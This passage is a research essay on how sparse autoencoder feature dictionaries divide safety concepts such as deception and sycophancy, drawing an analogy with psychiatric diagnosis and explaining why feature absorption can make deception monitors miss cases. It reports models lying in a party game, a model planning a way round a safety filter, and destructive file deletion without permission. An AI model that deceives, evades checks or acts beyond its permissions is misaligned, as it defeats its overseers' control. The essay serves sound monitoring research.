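# Choosing the Granularity of Safety-Relevant Concepts in Learned Feature Dictionaries

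## The question, and what psychiatry has to do with it

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model is doing in terms people can understand. One of its main tools breaks a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, called a feature dictionary. A person can try to name each feature, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, insecure code, or flattery. Anyone who wants to use a feature dictionary for safety work has to choose its granularity, which is how finely it should divide the concepts that matter.

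An engineer building a monitor for deception may find several relevant features to choose from. Gemma Scope, a public collection of feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, includes features labelled "deception and manipulation", "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "misinformation in news contexts" and "secrecy in interactions". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined all five. A wider search can find many more. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post about a model that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, reports 43 features whose activity differed between hiding something and admitting it. The engineer can watch one broad feature, watch a dozen narrow ones, or combine them into a single score that rises smoothly, with no obvious threshold between honesty and deception.

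Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem for decades. They have argued about whether depression and anxiety are two disorders or one, and whether either is something a person has or lacks, like a broken leg, or something everyone has to some degree, like blood pressure. They developed tests to distinguish these possibilities. Nobody appears to have run those tests on a feature dictionary, so psychiatry's lessons for interpretability rest on an analogy, which is stronger in some places than in others.

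### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. At each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of axes, one for each number. A direction is a line through that space along which some property of the text varies. For example, points further along one direction might come from text that has more to do with bridges.

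*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) built dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. It started from the hypotheses that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions, and that a network can hold more concepts than its space has axes by using almost perpendicular directions, which interfere only a little. If both are right, a single number in the list means little by itself, and the interpreter has to recover the directions.

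The usual instrument for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. The first layer converts the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths. With x for the activations, fᵢ for the strength of feature i, dᵢ for its direction and b for a constant offset, the rebuilt version is

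x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

and training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great deal of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalizes the use of features, with every direction scaled to length one, and the researcher sets its weight λ. This penalty drives most strengths to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so a dictionary can miss up to 35% of it.

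Researchers don't specify which concepts an autoencoder should learn, but they do choose how many features it has, which affects how broad or narrow those features are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a network that tracks three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it can then represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two. Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad one, and feature absorption occurs when a broad feature stops activating on cases that a narrower one has taken over. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the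 task.

Two other tools work with directions. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. The labels set the granularity in advance. If all dishonest answers share one label, the probe is trained to detect whatever they have in common. Probes can also run on feature strengths instead of raw activations, though *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from doing so for detecting deception. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs. DeLeeuw and colleagues could keep Llama 3.3 70B from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature for bananas, which is fair evidence that the feature was related to that concept.

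Dictionaries are no longer the only way to read activations, and they are not favoured everywhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted its main effort from decomposing models into components to safety work expected to be useful sooner, including monitoring. The granularity problem remains when the tool changes. A reviewer who reads that the model "is hiding something" must still decide whether hiding a password and hiding a mistake belong in the same category.

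### How many directions, and whether cases clump

The engineer's choice involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is how many directions the concept needs, which taxonomists call the choice between lumping and splitting. The second is how cases are distributed along any one direction. The concept is a category along that direction if the cases fall into clumps with a real gap between members and non-members, and a dimension if they vary by degree with no natural gap.

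How finely to divide a concept is a separate choice from whether to treat each division as a yes-or-no category or a quantity, and psychiatry has tried every combination. Dalal and Sivakumar (2009) recount in *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* that the United States census of 1840 counted people with mental illness and people with intellectual disability as a single category. By 1880 the census had seven categories. Modern diagnostic manuals have many more, and a patient either meets the criteria for a diagnosis or does not. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), a research classification, replaces these yes-or-no diagnoses with quantities, which McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025) describe in *New diagnosis in psychiatry* as ranging from over 100 narrow ones at its base to a single general factor at its top. A monitor could copy any of these designs.

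| | Present or absent | A matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit** | The 1840 census; an alarm that sounds whenever one deception feature is active | HiTOP's general factor; a single deception score |
| **Many units** | The diagnoses in the manuals; twelve deception features, each on or off | HiTOP's narrow dimensions; a profile of twelve scores |

A feature's strength can take any value from zero up, so a single feature can grade cases by degree. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The most common mistake is to take "the model has a deception feature" to mean that deception is one kind of thing that is either present or absent.

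A feature's strength could reflect how much of a property is present or only how closely the text resembles a typical example, so varying strength does not show that a concept is a dimension. For example, if a Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to text about the Louvre, that would reflect a resemblance between landmarks, not a small amount of the bridge. The many exact zeros in a feature's record do not show that the concept is a category either, because the sparsity penalty in training produces zeros whatever the underlying distribution. Finding a natural gap requires studying how cases are distributed before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero. Psychologists have a family of statistical tests for this kind of problem, called taxometric analysis.

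In practice, engineers choose a threshold. Anthropic describes a monitor that does this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026. Staff used an automated pipeline to find SAE features for a list of concepts that included deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task awards its score). They then sampled transcripts of the model's sessions during training, and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Such a threshold would identify unusual transcripts just as well if deception varied continuously, because every distribution has a 99th percentile. Dalal and Sivakumar compare the dimensional view of mental disorder to hypertension, where doctors likewise set a cut-off on a continuous quantity because they have to decide whom to treat.

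### The idea of sycophancy and the habit of it

A language model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Willison's blog note on *Scaling Monosemanticity* quotes a passage that names three related features in Claude 3 Sonnet: one for "yeah, me too" empathy, one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise. Before asking whether sycophancy is therefore three things, we should ask what the features respond to. A feature may become active because the model is reading about flattery, as in a novel with a fawning courtier, or because the model is flattering someone.

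In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) reads these results as showing that the sycophancy feature is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even possessing it, much as a small child can flatter a grandparent without knowing any word for it. Chalmers thinks sycophancy looks more like a disposition or a character trait than a concept. The model might have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, in which case the concept would be active too, but the published results do not establish that. Discussing their own deception features, Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

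An experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. They adapted a party game in which one player has a secret role and wins by concealing it, then tested models in the round where the other players demand the truth. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, however, four of the five features from the engineer's search were inactive during most of the lies, and only "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned features with deception labels fully down, then fully up, and the model kept lying. The automatic labels may be wrong, lying may be spread over many features, or the features may track deception as a topic. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it is small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model.

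In at least one case, however, features followed the model's conduct rather than the subject matter. Anthropic reports that when a safety filter stopped Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model planned a way round the block. Features related to evasion and secrecy became active as it wrote the plan, although the text did not mention concealment. Investigators chose this case because it was striking, and Anthropic interprets the features as indicating that the model was circumventing a check, but not that it regarded this as wrong. Staff also had to filter the output of Anthropic's monitor. They grouped the flagged transcripts with the help of a Claude model and discarded groups in which the model had only been reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

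This matters for granularity because a concept can split differently as a topic than as a behaviour. "Falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" divide deception by where people talk about it. A model that lies to its user about a failed test may be doing something that neither label covers, and adding more topics would not help.

### How psychiatry draws its lines

Two official manuals divide mental disorders into categories. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which dominates research. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine. Member countries use it to report their health statistics. The WHO released the current edition, ICD-11, in 2018, for use in routine care from January 2022, according to *The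 Italian ICD-11 field trial*.

Both manuals mostly define a disorder by a list of symptoms, of which a patient must have a certain number. Two people can therefore qualify for the same diagnosis with different symptoms. Dalal and Sivakumar point out that two siblings diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia may look completely different in the clinic. The boundaries between disorders are also a problem. If two disorders were separate categories, one would expect few patients to have a mixture of symptoms from both, a gap psychiatrists call a point of rarity. McGorry and colleagues list the lack of such gaps among the field's standing problems, along with the large number of patients who qualify for several diagnoses.

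HiTOP is one response. Researchers built it up from data on which symptoms and behaviours tend to occur together. Narrow dimensions such as insomnia and suspiciousness combine into larger factors, these into six broad spectra, and the spectra into the general factor. *Psychometric properties of the Child and Adolescent PsychProfiler v5* describes one branch, in which the internalising spectrum (roughly, troubles that a person turns inward) includes a distress factor, which in turn includes depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Users can choose the level that suits their purpose. The DSM may move somewhat in the same direction. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) outlines a proposal in which diagnoses would come at different levels of specificity and severity, and clinicians would also record symptoms that cut across many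 conditions.

Psychiatrists judge all these schemes by three standards, and each has a plausible counterpart for features.

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same case agree. *Pilot field testing of the chronic pain classification for ICD-11* distinguishes agreement between raters from one rater's agreement with their own earlier judgement. American psychiatry once had little of either kind. Dalal and Sivakumar write that at the start of the twentieth century there were almost as many classifications as mental hospitals, so a patient who changed hospitals could easily receive a different diagnosis. For a feature, the matching test would be whether two labellers who see the same examples give it the same name without conferring.

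Validity is how far a class captures what people say it captures, though Rodríguez Puente (2026) cautions in *The DSM validation method and its decision points* that the word has no widely accepted definition. The DSM's guidelines nonetheless list evidence for assessing it, including whether the condition runs in families, whether the diagnosis is stable over time, how the illness progresses and how it responds to treatment. Several of these kinds of evidence give poor support for the border between depression and anxiety. Dalal and Sivakumar note that family and twin studies suggest shared causes, and that doctors increasingly prescribe the same classes of drugs across the whole range of both. The matching test for a deception feature would be whether it is active when independent evidence shows that the model lied.

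Reliability "establishes a ceiling for validity", as Dalal and Sivakumar put it, because clinicians who cannot agree on who has a disorder will struggle to show that the diagnosis predicts anything. Even perfect agreement about a class, however, does not guarantee that the class is sound. Rodríguez Puente adds that when family studies favour one boundary and treatment response favours another, the data cannot settle which to use, so somebody has to make a value judgement. Interpreters should expect to face the same choice, for example when a broad feature catches more lies but narrow features explain them better.

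Clinical utility is the extent to which a classification helps people communicate, decide and act. A psychiatrist who finds psychosis has reason to consider antipsychotic drugs whatever the cause, so the broad label is useful even when the narrower diagnoses are disputed. A deception feature would be useful in this sense if its alarms led a reviewer to transcripts worth reading.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

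These matching tests rest on an analogy in which a transcript corresponds to a patient, an activation to a symptom, a feature to a diagnosis, and a labeller to a clinician. The labeller is the person or language model that names the feature. Each pairing is an inference and has a weak point.

Transcripts are the most troublesome because they are not independent. A thousand transcripts from one model are closer to a thousand recordings of one person than to a thousand people, and many may also come from a handful of prompt templates. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples. If n cases come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, the sample is worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. With 1,000 transcripts from 20 templates, 50 to a template, and a modest ρ of 0.2, that is about 93. A clump in such data may only reflect a shared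 template. The transcripts also sample only one model, however many there are, so a boundary that holds in Gemma may not hold in Claude.

Psychiatrists seldom disagree about what counts as one case, because each patient is one. For a language model, the unit is not obvious. The signal in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* appeared when the measurement covered only the model's own responses, but disappeared when it covered the full conversation.

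Activations differ from symptoms in two ways. First, an interpretability researcher can read every activation exactly, while a psychiatrist depends on the patient's reports and observed behaviour. Second, an activation is only a number, while a symptom such as "insomnia" is already a human concept. Narrow features may be better counterparts for symptoms, with broad features or groups of features corresponding to diagnoses.

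An autoencoder's features resemble HiTOP's groupings more than the DSM's diagnoses, because committees write the DSM's criteria, whereas the features come out of an optimisation. But HiTOP groups symptoms because they occur together in people. An autoencoder may combine "blue" and "square" into one feature even when colour and shape are statistically independent, because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two.

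Finally, a labeller does only part of a clinician's job, naming a feature once rather than judging each case separately. The name usually comes from the examples that activate the feature, and it then applies to every later transcript. The labeller may also be the model under study. Templeton and colleagues used Claude to interpret Claude's features, which Chalmers finds "somewhat questionable". Studies of agreement between psychiatrists are therefore more directly relevant to people judging whether a given transcript is deceptive than to the naming of features.

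Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over psychiatrists because they can copy a model, alter it and rerun it. Anthropic's staff took transcripts in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the act and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. Steering with directions for peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, and directions for frustration or paranoia did the reverse. A psychiatrist who suspected that calm made a patient reckless could not return the patient to the same moment and test both conditions. However, steering has the weakness that it may push a model into a state it would never reach on its own.

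## What the mathematics of sparse dictionaries predicts

Interpretability researchers have another advantage over psychiatrists. The boundaries in a feature dictionary come from minimising a known quantity, so researchers can calculate which ways of dividing a concept make that quantity small.

### The price of an active feature

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the total feature activation, where λ is a weight the researcher chooses. Neither term measures whether people can interpret the features, so two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error and total activation get the same score, even if people can name every feature in one and none in the other. Training will give concealment its own feature, separate from other kinds of deception, only if doing so lowers the sum.

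Researchers commonly keep features sparse in one of three ways. A sum penalty, like the one just described, grows with the total strength of the active features. A count penalty grows with the number of active features, regardless of their strength. A fixed limit allows at most k active features on each input and adds no penalty for using them. These methods lead to different predictions about granularity.

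Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used a count penalty to calculate when one broad feature is cheaper than several narrow ones. Suppose that all subtypes of a concept share a broad direction, and that each adds a part of its own, of length α, perpendicular to everything else. An input contains k subtypes at once. Using k narrow features rebuilds the input exactly and costs λk. Using only the broad feature costs λ but loses the k separate parts, which adds an error of α²k. The broad feature is therefore cheaper when

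λ > α²k / (k − 1)

When α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the better choice depends on how many kinds of deception a message contains. If it contains two, such as hiding a failed test and inventing a passing one, λ is below the threshold of 0.5, so two narrow features give a lower loss than one broad feature. If it contains four, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the broad feature gives the lower loss. If messages only ever contain one kind, the narrow features always give the lower loss, because one feature is active either way and the narrow one leaves no error. Whether the dictionary learns one broad deception feature or several narrow ones therefore depends on how many kinds occur together and on λ, the penalty on each active feature.

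In simulated data, the formula predicted the switch to within 6% in all 30 settings. Autoencoders trained on such data with a fixed limit came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a broad feature alongside narrow ones, a mixture that the formula does not cover.

### How a broad deception feature goes silent

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are deceptive, and 30 of those 100 involve concealment. The model represents deception with a direction D and concealment with an additional, perpendicular direction C. If we set every strength to 1 for simplicity, an ordinary lie produces the activation D, and a concealment produces D + C.

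The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction. The deception feature is active on all 100 deceptive inputs and the concealment feature on 30 of them, for a total of 130 activations. Another dictionary uses only 100. If its concealment feature points along D + C instead of C, that feature can reconstruct a concealment by itself, and the deception feature can stay off for those 30 inputs.

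| | Deception feature active | Concealment feature active | Total activations | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 100 | 30 | 130 | 0 |
| Concealment feature also carries deception | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |

Because of this effect, called feature absorption, a monitor on the deception feature misses 30 of the 100 deceptive inputs, including every case of concealment. An engineer who checks the feature by reading the inputs that activate it will find 70 examples of deception and no false alarms. The model still represents concealment as deceptive, so the gap comes entirely from the dictionary.

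Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a general version for the sum penalty. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs that contain both the broad and the narrow concept, and p₁₀ the share that contain only the broad one. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the broad direction that the narrow feature has taken over. The average total strength is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

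With the numbers above, the average total strength per input falls from 0.13 to 0.10 as δ rises from 0 to 1, while reconstruction stays perfect. Every small step towards absorption lowers the total, so training can reach it gradually. The proof lets the narrow feature's direction grow longer than one. If every direction must have length one, the absorbing feature needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, and absorption still lowers the total strength over the 1,000 inputs from 130 to about 112, instead of to 100.

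Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. In one dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words beginning with S activated on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter instead.

Deception is less clear-cut than spelling because its strength may vary and concealment is not always deceptive. A model that keeps a password secret on instruction, for example, may deceive nobody. Chanin and colleagues simulated both complications with four artificial concepts. When the strength of the broad concept varied, its feature had a strength of 1.00 if the concept occurred alone but only 0.22 if the narrow concept was also present. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would still miss the cases where both were present. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time,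 absorption was weaker but still visible.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a stronger result about the sum penalty, that in a fully optimised dictionary no feature is active only when another feature is active. Suppose a dictionary has features for "dog" and "labrador", and the angle between their directions is θ. At the optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range of strengths that the labrador feature takes while the dog feature is off, on a scale where the labrador feature's average strength is 0 and its minimum is −1. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador feature stays at its minimum whenever the dog feature is off, and the range is the single point −1. Therefore cos θ = 1, so the two features point in the same direction and are a single feature.

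Splitting avoids activating both "dog" and a breed feature by replacing "dog" with a feature for each breed. Absorption avoids it by keeping "dog" only for dogs whose breed has no feature. Either way, the resulting features are mutually exclusive. A penalty on the sum of activations can likewise turn a nested concept of deception into mutually exclusive features, so finding such features is poor evidence that the model itself represents those kinds of deception separately.

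The condition also provides a test, requiring little compute, of whether a dictionary suits the text it is applied to. In a dictionary for GPT-2, a small model, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of web text used in training, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. By the same reasoning, a dictionary trained on web text may have the wrong boundaries for AI agent transcripts.

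Given enough features, the sum penalty favors splitting until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. If two features together reconstruct an input, a single feature pointing in the input's direction can reconstruct it with less total strength, just as the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. Enlarging a dictionary trained with this penalty therefore makes it finer, but not necessarily more faithful to the concepts the model uses.

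### When a larger dictionary recovers the broad feature

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They suppose that a model has a definite list of basic features, which they call atomic, and that for every text x

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's activations on that text, each column of the matrix A is a vector of length one, and z(x) lists the strength of each feature. At most K of the M features are active on any text, and no strength is negative. The theory also requires different combinations of features to produce clearly different activations, so that f(x) determines the strengths. Three theorems follow from these assumptions, all verified with the proof checker Lean.

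The uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that describe every text exactly. It assumes that the texts cover every combination of K features, with enough variety in the strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces could contain them. Under this assumption, no exact dictionary can lower the limit K, and only the atomic dictionary has both M features and the limit K. An exact dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some text. For example, if there are 1,000 atomic features and at most 10 are active at once, a dictionary of 999 features must sometimes use 20 or more.

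Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with an invented word. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". They would then have as many words as if they had started with "tree" and "sidewalk", and would need two words instead of one to describe a lone tree.

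Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. The recovery theorem covers this case. It assumes a fixed limit of K active features, and a rebuilding error within a constant factor of the best possible for a dictionary of size m. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features that rank below the m most common. The dictionary recovers feature i whenever

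pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on how close a match one demands, but not on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers a growing set of the most common features. It grows slowly. If a feature's share falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times as large guarantees only about 10 times as many features, although dictionaries trained on simulated data recovered far more than the theorem promises.

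The hierarchy theorem extends this to nested concepts. It assumes that features come in families of one parent and two children, that each child occurs reasonably often, and that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The dictionary recovers all three features if pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋), where the shares now refer to families and ⌊m/3⌋ is a third of m, rounded down. A large enough dictionary would therefore have one feature active on all deception and a separate feature for each subtype.

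Absorption does not prevent this, for two reasons. Under a fixed limit, features cost nothing until the limit is reached, so cutting 130 activations to 100 saves nothing. The theorem also allows a child to be stronger than its parent. For deception and concealment with strengths z_D and z_C, and for any number s,

z_D D + z_C C = (z_D + s z_C) D + z_C (C − sD)

Full absorption corresponds to s = −1, which gives the deception feature a strength of z_D − z_C. This is negative whenever concealment is stronger than deception, and the autoencoder cannot produce negative strengths. Only s ≥ 0 always gives a strength it can produce, and the deception feature is then active whenever deception is present.

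Because s can still vary, the theorem guarantees when each feature is active but not its exact direction. A concealment feature pointing along C − sD could reliably detect concealment but point partly away from deception, which would matter if it were used for steering.

The broad feature can disappear in a dictionary of intermediate size. Peng and colleagues work through the example of "pet", "dog" and "cat". The same reasoning applies to deception, with concealment and fabrication as its subtypes.

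| Features available for the family | What the best dictionary contains | Is one feature active on all deception? |
|---|---|---|
| One | A blend, mostly deception | Yes |
| Two | Deception plus concealment; deception plus fabrication | No |
| Three | Deception; concealment; fabrication | Yes |

An engineer who compared only the first two sizes could wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of deception. Limiting active features too tightly can cause the same loss at any size, because the limit may leave room for only one feature from the family on each input.

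The hierarchy theorem does not contradict Dorrell's result, because a sum penalty and a fixed limit are different objectives. The limit is hard to choose in practice because nobody knows K for a real model. Templeton and colleagues used a sum penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Peng and colleagues suspect the penalty was too heavy. Many features related to the Golden Gate Bridge point in similar directions, as they would if each were a blend containing the same broad direction.

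### Does deception meet the assumptions?

All of these results assume that the model represents deception as a separate direction added to the others, but it may not. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A model could represent "the test failed" and "I am reporting that the test passed" without representing the mismatch between them. A dictionary could then describe the model perfectly and still contain no deception feature.

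Nested subtypes break the richness assumption, which requires texts on which the concealment feature is active and the deception feature is not. If concealment is by definition a kind of deception, no such text exists, and the uniqueness theorem does not apply. As the absorption example shows, uniqueness can then fail. A dictionary with D and D + C is the same size as one with D and C, describes every input exactly, and never uses more features on any input.

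The recovery theorem needs less variety, requiring only that whenever one feature is active, each of the others has at least some minimum chance of being absent. Whether deception meets this condition depends on the data. If players with the secret role in DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game always lied and nobody else ever did, a dictionary trained only on those games could not distinguish lying from having the role.

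The hierarchy theorem assumes that every deceptive input contains exactly one subtype of deception. In the worked example, 70 of the 100 deceptive inputs contain none, and an input in which a model hides a failed test and invents a passing one contains two. A theorist could add a subtype for "other deception" and another for each combination, but would then be choosing the granularity by hand.

Rarity may be the most serious problem in practice. Deception makes up a tenth of the inputs in the worked example, but ordinary training text probably contains very few cases of an AI model concealing its own actions from a user. The recovery theorem guarantees nothing for such a rare feature unless the features left out of the dictionary are even rarer in total. An engineer might do better to train the dictionary on data in which deception is common, which raises pᵢ without requiring more features.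 The dictionary's granularity would then depend partly on how the engineer collected the data.

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions only on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. A deception monitor usually processes activations token by token, and no one has yet run the same tests in that setting.

### Concepts that bend

A single direction can still represent a concept that varies by degree. Dorrell showed that if the variation runs along a straight line, an optimal dictionary needs only one feature for the concept, or two pointing opposite ways if the concept is above its minimum more than about half the time. The same is true when the cases form separate clumps along the line, so the number of features cannot be used to tell whether a concept is a category or a dimension.

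The prediction changes if the degrees trace a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. Gradually moving the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does. The paper's theory replaces each direction in the sum with a curve or surface, the simplest case being a straight ray. Each input then corresponds to one point on every curve or surface that is active.

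A dictionary can represent a curve in two ways. A few features can act as coordinates for the whole space containing the curve, so the same features are active at every point and only their strengths change. Alternatively, the features can tile the curve, each active on a single stretch. Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal decoder will find the shared coordinates if the reconstruction error is low, the number of features suits the space, and the directions overlap little. For a circle, the last condition requires the cosine between any two dictionary directions to be below one third.

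Tiling slightly reduces the sum penalty. For a circle of radius one, the average total strength needed to rebuild it exactly is 1.27 with four evenly spaced features, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found small reductions of this kind at the same three sizes, and warned that the extra features may leave fewer features for rarer concepts.

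Suppose a model represented deception along a curve from tactful omission through exaggeration to outright fabrication. A large dictionary could divide the curve into segments, and a labeller could give each one a sensible name. The labels would look like kinds of deception, although the model represented only degrees. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries are less orderly, dividing some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features. Searching for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other recovered curves that no single feature revealed.

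Peng and colleagues, however, show that correlations between the strengths of ordinary features can produce such curves even when the features' directions are unrelated, so finding a curve does not prove that directions are the wrong units. Agreement between dictionaries would help, but it is hard to guarantee on curved data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives four conditions for it: low rebuilding error, dense coverage of the curve, clearly different directions for concepts that occur together, and enough variety in which concepts do so. Data on deception by AI models would probably not cover the curve densely enough.

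### How the design limits what a dictionary can find

The rule that switches features on also affects the shape of the boundary between inputs that activate a feature and inputs that don't. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares three common rules. Under ReLU, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activations is above zero. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, sets a higher threshold. Both give every feature a flat boundary. TopK keeps only the k strongest features, so each feature's boundary depends on the other features and can have a more complicated shape.

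Hindupur and colleagues tested these rules on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could separate it from the others. Otherwise, their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, never exceeded 0.5. In a test with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK rebuilt each cluster well only when k was larger than its number of dimensions. A k that suits simple concepts could therefore be too small for a complicated one. The researchers point to evidence that refusal, in which a model declines a request, has several axes, including role-playing and hypothetical stories.

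A flat boundary could fail to separate deceptive reports from accurate ones. If reports lie along a line from those that understate a result to those that overstate it, the accurate ones are in the middle, and no single cut puts all the misleading ones on the same side. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition. One ReLU feature can separate a concept only if the smallest convex region around its examples does not overlap the smallest convex region around everything else. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Requiring several features to be active at once does not help in this example, because any region they define that includes both extremes also includes the middle. A monitor that flags a report when either of two features is active would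 work.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose features respond to an input's distance from learned reference points. It identified both kinds of cluster perfectly, but it works best when distance separates the concepts. If the researcher sets the sparsity too high, its features may capture special cases instead of general concepts. The experiments used only mutually exclusive concepts, so they do not show how SpaDE would handle an input that involves both deception and concealment.

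## Experiments that retrain the dictionary

In theory, a broad deception feature may break up for good in a larger dictionary, or it may disappear and later return, depending on how training keeps features sparse. Researchers can test this by training a new dictionary on the same model and changing one thing, such as the number of features, the random seed, the training text or the dictionary's design. If a boundary between features moves when only the seed changes, it came from the dictionary's training run rather than from the model.

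None of the studies below tested deception or sycophancy. They either used concepts that are easy to label, such as a word's first letter, or compared dictionaries without using labels. Any conclusion drawn from them about deception features is therefore an inference.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Leask and colleagues recount that one feature in that work responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported a less tidy split in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, where a single yes-or-no attribute split into ten or more features with no clear meaning. If deception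 split like that, no list of its subtypes would match the resulting features.

As a dictionary grows, it splits existing features and also adds features for new information. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and copied features from larger ones into smaller ones. A copied feature that lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error carries information that dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information it already had.

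Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the cosine between two features' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43%, were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a cosine of about 0.3.

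When a dictionary splits deception into several features, an engineer can add their scores together. But if the dictionary has no feature for concealment, information about it may be lost in the reconstruction error, where no combination of the existing features can recover it.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once, as if training had merged them. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian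 cities.

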